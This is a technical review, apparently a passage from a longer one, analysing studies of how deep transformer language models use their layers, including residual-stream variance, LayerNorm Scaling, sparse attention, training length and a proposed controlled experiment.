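In their text, Muhtar and colleagues instead report that usefulness fell from 0.75 at 12 layers to 0.53 at 32, which would mean 9 effective layers out of 12 and 17 out of 32. The figures for 32 layers differ by only one layer, but 0.75 and 12 out of 12 can't both be right. They also give 0.75 and 0.53 for a comparison of models with 16 and 32 layers and equal numbers of parameters, so they may have mixed up the two comparisons. In both versions, the number of effective layers rises with depth, but their share of the total falls.

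The exact share of effective layers depends on the threshold. In a 32-layer model, it was 0.72 (23 layers) with a threshold of 5 per cent, 0.56 (18 layers) with 10 per cent and 0.44 (14 layers) with 20 per cent. Nine of the 32 layers fall between the lowest and highest thresholds, although Muhtar and colleagues say that very few layers lie near the boundary. The deeper model had the smaller share of effective layers at all three thresholds.

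Increasing the depth from 12 to 32 layers multiplied the number of parameters by 2.6 but reduced the loss by only 0.018, or 0.7 per cent. However, the deeper models had less data for each parameter, about 4 tokens at 32 layers compared with 11 at 12 layers, and longer training might have widened their lead. The usefulness threshold is also high by comparison, since a single layer must be worth about 14 times this whole improvement to count as effective.

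### What the later layers do

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied much larger, fully trained models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B. They compared the length of each layer's update with the length of the residual stream. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The drop was especially large for attention.

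The direction of the updates changed at the same point. Apart from the first layers, updates in the first half mostly erased or replaced parts of the stream, while updates in the second half strengthened what was already there. Strengthening updates also make the stream's variance grow faster than updates unrelated to its content would.

Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on what later layers computed, but it changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The causal score doesn't measure this effect on the prediction. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a late layer only for earlier tokens, it had little effect on later tokens. The upper half of the model therefore passes little new information from earlier tokens to later ones.

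Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers mainly refines the probabilities for the next token. To check this, they applied the model's final prediction step to the residual stream after each layer. From about the middle layer onwards, the result moved steadily towards the final prediction. This refinement lowers the training loss, but it may matter less if a user needs only the most likely answer.

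Larger models seem to spread this division of labour over more layers. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the internal vectors of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the number of effective layers grows with model size, while their share of all layers stays about the same. Training on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 didn't significantly increase that share.

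*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) offers an explanation for why such layers still help. It finds that loss scales inversely with depth, probably because similar layers average out one another's errors. If ten layers each estimate the same correction, with independent errors of variance 1, their average has an error variance of 0.1. Removing any one layer does little harm, since it raises the variance only to about 0.11, but removing nine raises it to 1.

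### Layers needed only for some inputs

A layer can also be easy to remove because it matters for few inputs. If removing a layer affects only 1 per cent of tokens but raises their loss by 5, the average loss rises by 0.05. This is 2 per cent of a typical loss of 2.6, well below every threshold for usefulness, even though the model now predicts those tokens far worse. Csordás and colleagues therefore took the largest effect over all tokens and prompts when they skipped layers, but the formula for the causal score does not take this maximum.

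Mathematics is the clearest example. Csordás and colleagues cite an experiment by Gromov and colleagues in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on its MMLU score but harmed its mathematics. Other experiments that skipped or swapped layers found the same exception. A pruning test based on general knowledge questions can therefore make the late layers look more expendable than they are.

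If late layers were reserved for difficult problems, we would expect harder problems to use them more. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average position of the layers weighted by importance:

d = (1·e₁ + 2·e₂ + … + L·e_L) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L)

Here e is a layer's effect on the computations for future tokens. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of math problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* also found about the same effective depth across tasks of different difficulty.

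These results weaken the objection but do not refute it. The depth score leaves out work that a late layer does only for the current token, and the test used just 20 examples at each level of difficulty. Harder problems might also lead a model to do different work in the same layers.

The training objective may be part of the reason. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained only on mathematics did use more layers for later steps of a calculation. They used more of their depth when the loss covered the answers but not the questions, perhaps because they no longer had to predict the questions, which are unpredictable. Leaving the questions out of the loss raised accuracy on longer multiplication and division problems from 41 to 48 per cent in a standard transformer, and from 36 to 63 per cent in MoEUT, a design that reuses the same layers several times. These were exploratory tests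 on a few examples, but they suggest that Pre-LN isn't the only reason language models leave depth unused.

### Remedies that leave attention unchanged

Sun, Song and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the normalised input of every block in layer ℓ by the square root of ℓ:

LN(x) / √ℓ

In a model with 130 million parameters, this kept the variance of the last layer at about 25, compared with up to 175 under ordinary Pre-LN. Removing deep layers then did more damage, and adjacent layers became less alike. The next table compares the loss in these experiments with the loss in two longer training runs by Kapl and colleagues.

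| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Loss, Pre-LN | Loss, LayerNorm Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Song and colleagues | 130 million | 17 | 3.29 | 3.25 |
| Sun, Song and colleagues | 1 billion | 9 | 2.83 | 2.75 |
| Sun, Song and colleagues | 7 billion | 3 | 2.69 | 2.50 |
| Kapl and colleagues | 360 million | 556 | 2.18 | 2.16 |
| Kapl and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 235 | 1.96 | 1.97 |

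LayerNorm Scaling produced large gains only in the short runs, and ordinary Pre-LN may catch up when it has enough data. A faster start doesn't fully explain the gains, because in the 7-billion-parameter run LayerNorm Scaling improved slightly more slowly at first and then pulled ahead. Sun, Song and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every method at a given model size, which could have favoured one of them.

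Surprisingly, Kapl and colleagues found that LayerNorm Scaling made a model use its late layers less. The depth score fell, and the model reached its best accuracy at an earlier layer than an ordinary model did. A simple calculation is consistent with this. After 100 independent updates of variance 1, the next update is a tenth as long as the residual stream. If update ℓ has variance 1/ℓ instead, the stream's variance after 100 updates is only 5.2, but the next update is just 4 per cent as long as the stream. Controlling the variance therefore doesn't by itself give late layers more influence. Training can also undo the scaling, because the normalisation has its own learned scale, so any lasting benefit must come from how the model learns.

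The method also makes attention scores smaller at the start of training. In layer ℓ, queries and keys both shrink by a factor of √ℓ, so the scores shrink by a factor of ℓ. Scores in layer 16 therefore start at one sixteenth of their usual size. The query and key matrices have to grow before deep heads can concentrate their attention.

Scaled initialisation, an older remedy, makes some of a model's initial matrices smaller, typically by a factor of √(2L) for L layers, and doesn't otherwise change training. In the 130-million-parameter model of Sun, Song and colleagues, it lowered perplexity from 26.73 to 26.04. LayerNorm Scaling alone gave 25.76, and the two combined gave 25.80. In a 16-layer model, Muhtar and colleagues found that scaled initialisation cut the last layer's variance from about 3,000 to 2,000, but usefulness stayed at 0.81 and the loss rose from 2.70 to 2.71. A moderate reduction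 in variance evidently isn't enough to make more layers effective.

*Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a large dense model with sandwich normalisation, in which the learned scale of the second normalisation starts at a smaller value in models with more layers. This design was meant to stabilise training, so it isn't direct evidence about the use of late layers.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) compared designs with up to 512 layers and tuned the learning rate separately for each. LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, whereas ordinary Pre-LN kept improving up to 256 and got worse only at 512. DeepNet, a normalisation method designed for very deep models, improved at every depth. The paper's own design, which widens the residual stream instead of damping it, had the lowest loss throughout. These results count against a suggestion in *IMU-1* (2026), a training recipe for small models that adopts LayerNorm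 Scaling, that the method may help more at greater depth.

This comparison makes the curse of depth look less severe at commonly used depths. GLM-5.2, for example, has 78 layers, far fewer than the 256 at which Pre-LN stopped improving. Adding layers still improves a model below that point, though the gains shrink well before it.

Growing a model during training has produced the clearest increase in the use of late layers. Kapl and colleagues started with four layers and repeatedly inserted four more in the middle, copied from existing ones. At 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers, an ordinary model reached its final accuracy on a variable-assignment task by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The model grown with the best method scored 18.6 per cent on mathematical word problems, compared with 13.8 for the ordinary model, and 47.3 against 34.8 on simple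 reasoning tasks. Both models had a loss of 1.96 on ordinary text, so comparing loss alone would have missed the improvement.

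## Does sparser attention make deep layers more useful?

When Muhtar and colleagues trained models on longer inputs, attention became sparser and the variance of the residual stream fell. Up to a point, one or two more of the 16 layers also became effective. They attribute this gain to sparsity, but the longer inputs also changed the number of training updates and the amount of text in each. Their theory also doesn't connect sparse attention to lower variance.

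The argument has three premises:

1. Longer training inputs make attention sparser.
2. Sparsity slows the growth of variance from layer to layer.
3. Lower variance makes deep layers more useful.

The third premise comes from Sun, Song and colleagues, who traced the weakness of late layers in Pre-LN models to growing variance. Muhtar and colleagues wrote in their March 2026 preprint that sparsity regulates variance "and thereby improves depth utilization". In the version ICML accepted, they wrote more cautiously that such mechanisms "are associated with improved depth utilization".

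### Training lengths from 256 to 8,192 tokens

The models in the main experiment had 16 layers and 1.2 billion parameters, and each was trained on 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. A higher score in the table means a model relies more on its layers or on their order. The last column converts the usefulness score into a number of effective layers.

| Training length | Perplexity | Causal score | Permutation score | Usefulness | Effective layers |
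|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 18.51 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 11 |
| 512 | 15.71 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 12 |
| 1,024 | 14.77 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 12 |
| 2,048 | 14.51 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 13 |
| 4,096 | 14.52 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 13 |
| 8,192 | 16.30 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 12 |

The variance after the last layer fell as the training length rose. To compare attention, Muhtar and colleagues ran all the models on held-out texts of 8,192 tokens. As training length rose, the shares of attention weights below 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.000001 all increased, and attention entropy fell. The same pattern appeared on texts of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens.

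This is good evidence for the first premise. All the models read texts of the same length, so the fixed thresholds can't produce the trend by themselves. The result also fits the theory of dispersion, since training on longer inputs rewards wider gaps between attention scores. But it concerns training length, and doesn't mean that a given model's attention concentrates when its input grows.

The sharper attention may have causes other than better selection of relevant tokens. At 8,192 tokens, the inputs were 32 times as long as any used to train the 256-token model, which may have blurred its attention. The tests at 512 tokens, only twice its training length, make this less of a concern. Most web pages are also much shorter than 8,192 tokens, so the long training sequences presumably joined several unrelated pages. A model could lower its loss on these sequences just by ignoring the other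 pages.

Attention sinks are another possible cause, because a stronger sink makes attention look sparser even if the head retrieves nothing. Sun, Canziani and colleagues concluded that sinks depend mainly on the size of the attention heads and on the distribution of context lengths in training. But the maximum training length barely changed the share of sink heads in their models, so this explanation is uncertain. Measuring sparsity without the first token would test it.

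Perplexity was lowest at 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, and Muhtar and colleagues call 2,048 the "sweet spot" on their project page. Much of the improvement over 256 tokens probably has little to do with depth, because a model trained on such short texts never learns to use more distant context.

At 8,192 tokens, variance fell further, but perplexity and usefulness got worse. Muhtar and colleagues call this over-dampening, meaning that too little variance restricts what the model can learn. This makes the third premise hard to test, because if less variance can help or harm, the theory has to predict where the effect reverses. So far, the optimum is known only from the results.

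### Weight decay, shared keys and experts

Muhtar and colleagues also tested three changes that don't act directly on attention weights. All the models in the next table have 16 layers.

| Model | Perplexity | Causal score | Permutation score | Effective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0 | 15.63 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 12 |
| Weight decay 0.01 | 15.20 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 12 |
| Weight decay 0.1 | 14.83 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 13 |
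| Weight decay 1 | 15.55 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Weight decay 3 | 773.42 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 10 |
| Separate keys and values for each head | 14.52 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 13 |
| Shared by groups of 4 heads | 14.50 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 14 |
| Shared by all 16 heads | 14.47 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 14 |
| Dense, 400 million parameters | 17.56 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 14 |
| Experts, 2 billion (400 million active) | 15.89 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 15 |
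| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 14.52 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 13 |
| Experts, 7 billion (1 billion active) | 13.82 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 15 |

Stronger weight decay lowered the variance throughout. Values up to 0.1 also improved perplexity and usefulness. At 1 and 3, the variance after the last layer dropped below 25, and the models used fewer layers. With a weight decay of 3, most parameters were smaller than 0.01 and the model had practically stopped working, yet 10 of its 16 layers still counted as effective. Layers can count as effective in such a model because the usefulness score measures how much a layer matters to the model's current loss, even if that loss is very high.

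Sharing one set of keys and values among all heads halved the variance. Perplexity improved by only 0.05, and the models with shared keys and values were also trained on up to 12 per cent more tokens to match the ordinary model's compute.

Experts had the largest effect, reducing the variance about sixfold in the smaller comparison and threefold in the larger one. Perplexity fell by 1.67 and 0.70, although the paper's text reports a gain of more than 2. But the expert models had five to seven times as many total parameters as the dense ones. The smaller expert model also used token vectors half as wide as its dense counterpart's, and the larger one trained at a learning rate of 0.0004 instead of 0.001. Either difference could have affected the variance.

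The paper attributes the effect of experts to averaging. If a layer averages the outputs of k independent experts, the variance of the average is 1/k of a single expert's. The larger model used 8 experts per token and the smaller one used 4 plus a fifth shared by all tokens, so the larger model should have shown the bigger reduction, but it showed the smaller one. Muhtar and colleagues describe the 1/k rule as an idealisation, because trained experts aren't independent and don't get equal weights.

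They also use averaging to explain shared keys, this time over the G heads in a group, assuming uniform attention and roughly independent head outputs. But under uniform attention, heads that share values produce identical outputs, and averaging identical outputs doesn't reduce variance.

### The combined recipe

In their last experiment, Muhtar and colleagues doubled the depth to 32 layers and added the changes step by step. They made the layers narrower to keep active parameters at 1.2 billion, and trained every model on 10 billion tokens. They measured accuracy as the average score on ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (text endings), which they had also used in their depth series.

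| Model | Accuracy | Gain from this step | Usefulness | Effective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, 1,024 tokens | 39.5 | | 0.75 | 12 of 16 |
| 32 layers, 1,024 tokens | 39.0 | −0.5 | 0.53 | 17 of 32 |
| Training length raised to 4,096 | 40.0 | +1.0 | 0.59 | 19 of 32 |
| Weight decay raised to 0.3 | 41.4 | +1.4 | 0.63 | 20 of 32 |
| Shared keys and experts added | 44.1 | +2.7 | 0.75 | 24 of 32 |

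Increasing the training length to 8,192 brought diminishing returns. A weight decay of 0.6 was competitive, but a weight decay of 1 made both accuracy and usefulness worse.

The final model scores 4.6 percentage points higher than the 16-layer one. Chance variation in the test questions gives each score a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the gain is well beyond what that variation would explain. The changes at the first two steps, −0.5 and +1.0 points, are too small to interpret with confidence.

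More than half of the gain over the plain 32-layer model came with the last step. The published dimensions imply that the resulting model has about 8 billion parameters, nearly seven times as many as the others, though it uses only 1.2 billion for each token. Adding experts usually improves a model at any depth, so we would need a 16-layer model with the same total and active parameters, training length and weight decay to find out whether the extra layers contributed. The recipe is useful to developers who want a better model for a given amount of computation per token, but it is weak evidence about depth and even weaker evidence about sparse attention.

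### Variance in the theorems

The first theorem in Muhtar and colleagues' paper describes a stack of layers without normalisation:

rₗ₊₁ = rₗ + Wₗ Dₗ rₗ

Here r is a vector in the residual stream, W is a random matrix, and D is a mask that sets some of the vector's entries to zero. Suppose the mask keeps a share ρ of the vector's squared length, and W multiplies squared length by at most α on average. The variance then grows in each layer by a factor of at most

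(1 + √(αρ))²

A sparser mask lowers this limit on the variance. With α = 1, the limit is 4 if the mask keeps everything and 2.9 if it keeps half.

The theorem doesn't describe sparse attention, because the mask removes features of a single token's vector, while sparse attention removes other tokens from a weighted sum and can leave every feature in use. Lowering the upper bound on the variance also doesn't guarantee a lower variance. Finally, the updates in this recursion grow with the stream, whereas Pre-LN rescales each block's input to a standard size however large the stream has become.

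A second theorem extends the result to attention and feed-forward blocks, again with a mask on features. The attention weights affect the theorem's limit on variance only through a constant κ, which caps how far the attention matrix can stretch the values. With a causal mask, κ can stay below 2 if every query spreads its attention evenly. If all n queries put their whole weight on the first token, κ has to be at least √n, or about 91 for 8,192 tokens, so concentrating attention this way loosens the limit on variance.

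Muhtar and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They write that the formula is only an analogy for sparsity that arises during training, because the mask, parameters and activations then depend on one another.

Theorem 4 is about length itself. It assumes that a query attends evenly to T tokens, whose values are independent with mean zero and variance σ². The output is their average, so its variance is σ²/T and falls as the input grows. But even attention is the opposite of sparse attention. On the way to this result, the proof derives a formula for any set of attention weights a₁ to a_T:

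variance = σ² · (a₁² + … + a_T²)

The sum of squares is 1 divided by the effective number of tokens. The next table applies the formula to the four rows that illustrated the measures of sparsity.

| Attention row | Effective number of tokens | Variance of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Even over 256 tokens | 256 | 0.004σ² |
| Even over 8,192 tokens | 8,192 | 0.0001σ² |
| Even over 64 of 8,192 tokens | 64 | 0.016σ² |
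| Half on one of 8,192 tokens | 4 | 0.25σ² |

A longer input lowers the variance if attention spreads over the added tokens, but raises it if attention concentrates on fewer tokens, which is the first premise. The row concentrated on 64 tokens has four times the variance of the row spread evenly over 256 tokens, although its input is 32 times as long.

The two trends can occur together when the number of attended tokens grows more slowly than the input. Attention then covers a smaller share of the context, but the variance still falls because more tokens enter the average. Muhtar and colleagues say that the theorem captures only this averaging effect and doesn't prove that long training inputs make attention sparse.

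Attention sinks are an exception, because their value vectors are short and the formula assumes that all values have the same variance. If 93 per cent of a head's attention goes to a token with a value of zero, the variance of the head's output shrinks to 0.5 per cent of what it would be without the sink. Stronger sinks would therefore make attention sparser and lower the variance. But they would do so by switching heads off, which seems unlikely to make a layer more useful.

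### Falling variance as a defect

Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, measured the averaging effect in a trained model. They gave Llama-3.2-1B 100 inputs of each length and recorded how much one entry of the first layer's attention output varied across the inputs at each length. With random tokens and no position encoding, the standard deviation fell roughly as 1/√N, where N is the input length, so the variance fell roughly as 1/N. Both also fell clearly with ordinary sentences and position encoding. They attribute the decline to dispersion, so low variance in this experiment was a sign that attention had spread out.

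Li and colleagues also consider this smaller variation harmful, because a feed-forward network that learned from the attention outputs of short inputs has to work with much less variation on long ones. To test this, they trained networks with one attention layer on sets of at most 16 items and added layer normalisation after attention, which restores the size of the outputs. On sets of 1,024 items, normalisation raised accuracy from 78.0 to 81.0 per cent at finding the largest item and from 67.6 to 71.7 per cent at looking up a value, averaged over 100 training runs. It recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy, probably because it can't restore information that averaging has already blurred.

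These results don't directly contradict the length series. Li and colleagues changed the length only at evaluation, whereas the feed-forward blocks in the length series could adapt to the variance of long inputs during training. But the same quantity can't indicate health in one case and damage in the other unless another measurement distinguishes the two cases.

A lower final variance also isn't enough to make late layers contribute more, as the results with LayerNorm Scaling suggested. If every block's update shrinks by half, the variance that the updates add to the stream falls to a quarter, but each update is still the same fraction of what the earlier blocks have added. How much late layers contribute depends on how quickly the stream grows relative to the new updates, which the variance after the last layer doesn't measure.

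Most of the variance may come from outside attention, since the variance of feed-forward outputs grew faster with depth. Muhtar and colleagues suggest that the residual connections also contribute to the accumulation of variance. A change in attention would then have to act largely through its effect on the feed-forward blocks, which none of the theorems describe.

### Fewer and larger updates

Every batch in the length series contained 256 sequences, regardless of length. The paper doesn't list the number of updates for each model, but we can calculate it by dividing the 5 billion tokens by the number of tokens in a batch.

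| Training length | Tokens per update | Updates | Share spent on warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 66,000 | 76,300 | 1% |
| 512 | 131,000 | 38,100 | 3% |
| 1,024 | 262,000 | 19,100 | 5% |
| 2,048 | 524,000 | 9,500 | 10% |
| 4,096 | 1.05 million | 4,800 | 21% |
| 8,192 | 2.1 million | 2,400 | 42% |

The learning rate rose over the first 1,000 updates to a peak of 0.001, the same for every sequence length. This left the model trained on 8,192-token sequences with only about 1,400 updates after warm-up. Too little training is a simpler explanation for its poor perplexity than too little variance.

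A better-controlled study supports this reading. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models on sequences of 512 to 32,768 tokens. They put fewer sequences in each batch when the sequences were longer, so every model trained on about 1.05 million tokens per update for 9,537 updates. Language modelling improved up to about 8,192 tokens and then worsened, so the decline came later than in the length series. The comparison isn't exact, because these models had at most 750 million parameters and were trained on books.

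Uzunoglu and colleagues also show that equal updates don't remove every effect of length. Accuracy on general language understanding and on questions without supporting text peaked at around 2,048 tokens. When they kept the sequences long but removed the long-range context, both the improvement and the decline disappeared. They argue that a model with plenty of useful context is under less pressure to store knowledge in its parameters, and report that informative context shifts training pressure from the feed-forward blocks to attention. If the same shift happened in the length series, the feed-forward outputs might have grown less, and variance would have fallen without sparsity playing any part, though nobody seems to have tested this.

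The number of updates could also affect variance directly, since parameters have more time to grow in a longer run. Muhtar and colleagues partly address this by aligning their main graph of variance to the run with the fewest updates. If the graph compares the models after equal numbers of updates, the number of updates alone can't explain the differences. But after 2,400 updates, the 8,192-token model has seen all 5 billion tokens and its learning rate has fallen from its peak, while the 256-token model has seen about 156 million tokens and is only 3 per cent of the way through its run.

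The total effect of weight decay also differs between the runs, because it acts at every update. By itself, it would shrink an initial parameter to about 2 per cent of its size over the 256-token run, but only to about 89 per cent over the 8,192-token run. According to Muhtar and colleagues' account of weight decay, the 256-token model should therefore have had the lowest variance, but it had the highest. So weight decay can't have produced the trend, and it may have hidden part of a real effect of length.

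### One layer out of sixteen

With 16 layers, the usefulness score can change only in steps of about 0.06, so the rise from 0.75 to 0.81 between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens means that one more layer crossed the 10 per cent threshold. The score for a 16-layer model trained on 1,024-token sequences differs by the same amount between two of the paper's experiments, apparently with the same settings. It is 0.75 in the length series and 0.81 in the test of initialisation.

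The permutation score of 0.81 at 4,096 tokens is almost certainly a mistake. The same configuration is the baseline in the comparisons for shared keys and experts, where its perplexity, causal score and usefulness are identical but its permutation score is 0.51. The 0.81 was probably copied from the usefulness score beside it. With 0.51, the permutation scores rise smoothly from 256 to 4,096 tokens, which makes the series more convincing.

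Muhtar and colleagues average the variance and attention measurements in the length series over three random seeds, which makes those trends more reliable. The usefulness scores may not be averages. All six are exact multiples of 1/16, whereas an average over three models would often fall between multiples. Either the three models had the same score at every length, or the scores come from single models.

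The researchers also checked whether their conclusion depends on the 10 per cent threshold. The table gives the number of effective layers as the training length rises from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens.

| Required rise in loss | 16-layer model | 32-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 to 16 | 23 to 24 |
| 10% | 12 to 13 | 18 to 19 |
| 20% | 10 to 12 | 14 to 18 |

The number rises in all six comparisons, so the choice of threshold didn't create the association. The threshold does affect the size of the gain, which ranges from one layer to four. The six comparisons aren't independent, because each column uses the same pair of models. In both pairs, training on longer sequences presumably also involved fewer updates.

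The check on initialisation gives stronger results. Scaled initialisation alone had cut the variance only moderately and hadn't made the layers more useful. When Muhtar and colleagues combined it with 4,096-token sequences, the variance fell from about 2,000 to 500, the loss fell from 2.71 to 2.64, and all 16 layers became effective. Longer sequences evidently have an effect that this initialisation lacks. But in the length series, only 13 layers were effective at 4,096 tokens with the standard initialisation. The two changes may reinforce each other, or the number of effective layers may vary by more than one between runs.

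### Separating sparsity from length

Sliding windows or native sparse attention would allow a more direct test, because they can make attention sparse without changing the length of the text. No published study seems to have measured how they affect variance and layer usefulness while keeping everything else the same.

The closest survey, *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026), measured how similar the residual stream is at different layers in 16 language models. It summarised the result as one number, which would equal the number of layers if the states had nothing in common. Gemma-3-12b, which uses sliding-window attention in most of its layers, was the only model whose layers were less alike than a reference built from unrelated updates. This exception disappeared when each token's vector was normalised before averaging, so a few very large activations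 explain it better than the sliding windows do.

Gahtan and colleagues' measure also can't identify unused layers. Even if every layer adds an entirely new update, the score stays below 2 at any depth, because each state contains all the updates before it. They therefore warn against treating a low score as evidence of wasted depth.

Reasoning models are weak evidence against the idea that longer text generally makes deep layers more useful. They learn from long chains of reasoning without using more of their depth, and *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* attributes their better answers to the longer context rather than deeper computation per token. But the reasoning training came after pretraining, when the division of work between layers may already be hard to change.

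To separate the possible causes, an experiment could fix the number of updates and the tokens per update, as Uzunoglu and colleagues did, and use documents long enough to fill every sequence. It would need four comparisons.

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Full attention on 1,024 or 8,192 tokens | Length, with equal updates |
| Softmax or alpha-entmax on 8,192 tokens | Concentration, with equal length |
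| Full attention or a 1,024-token window on 8,192 tokens | Access to distant text, with equal length |
| Attention outputs held at their usual size or at half of it | Smaller attention outputs, with the same attention rule |

If sparsity makes deep layers useful by lowering variance, alpha-entmax should lower variance and make those layers more useful at the same length. But according to the formula in Theorem 4, alpha-entmax should raise variance, at least in heads that don't rely on a sink. If variance alone matters, halving the attention outputs should help as much as sparse attention that reaches the same variance. If the original result came from the number of updates, the first comparison should show little difference.

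The experiment would need finer measurements than a count of effective layers. It should record how much the loss rises when each layer is replaced, which is more informative than whether the rise passes 10 per cent, and the variance at every layer, which would show how fast the residual stream grows. It should run all the models on the same texts and report the first token's attention separately. Each version would also need its own learning rate and several random seeds.

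According to *SSA*, training only with sparse attention leaves gaps in the gradients, so a sparse model might use its layers poorly for reasons unrelated to variance. Testing several degrees of sparsity would help, because the harm from a very strict limit could otherwise hide a benefit from moderate sparsity.

Part of this wouldn't require new training. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) describes models with windows from 64 to 4,096 tokens. It compares the residual-stream vectors of nearby and distant tokens after the first, middle and last windowed layers, and finds that window size clearly affects how similar they are. Variance and layer usefulness could be calculated from the same models.
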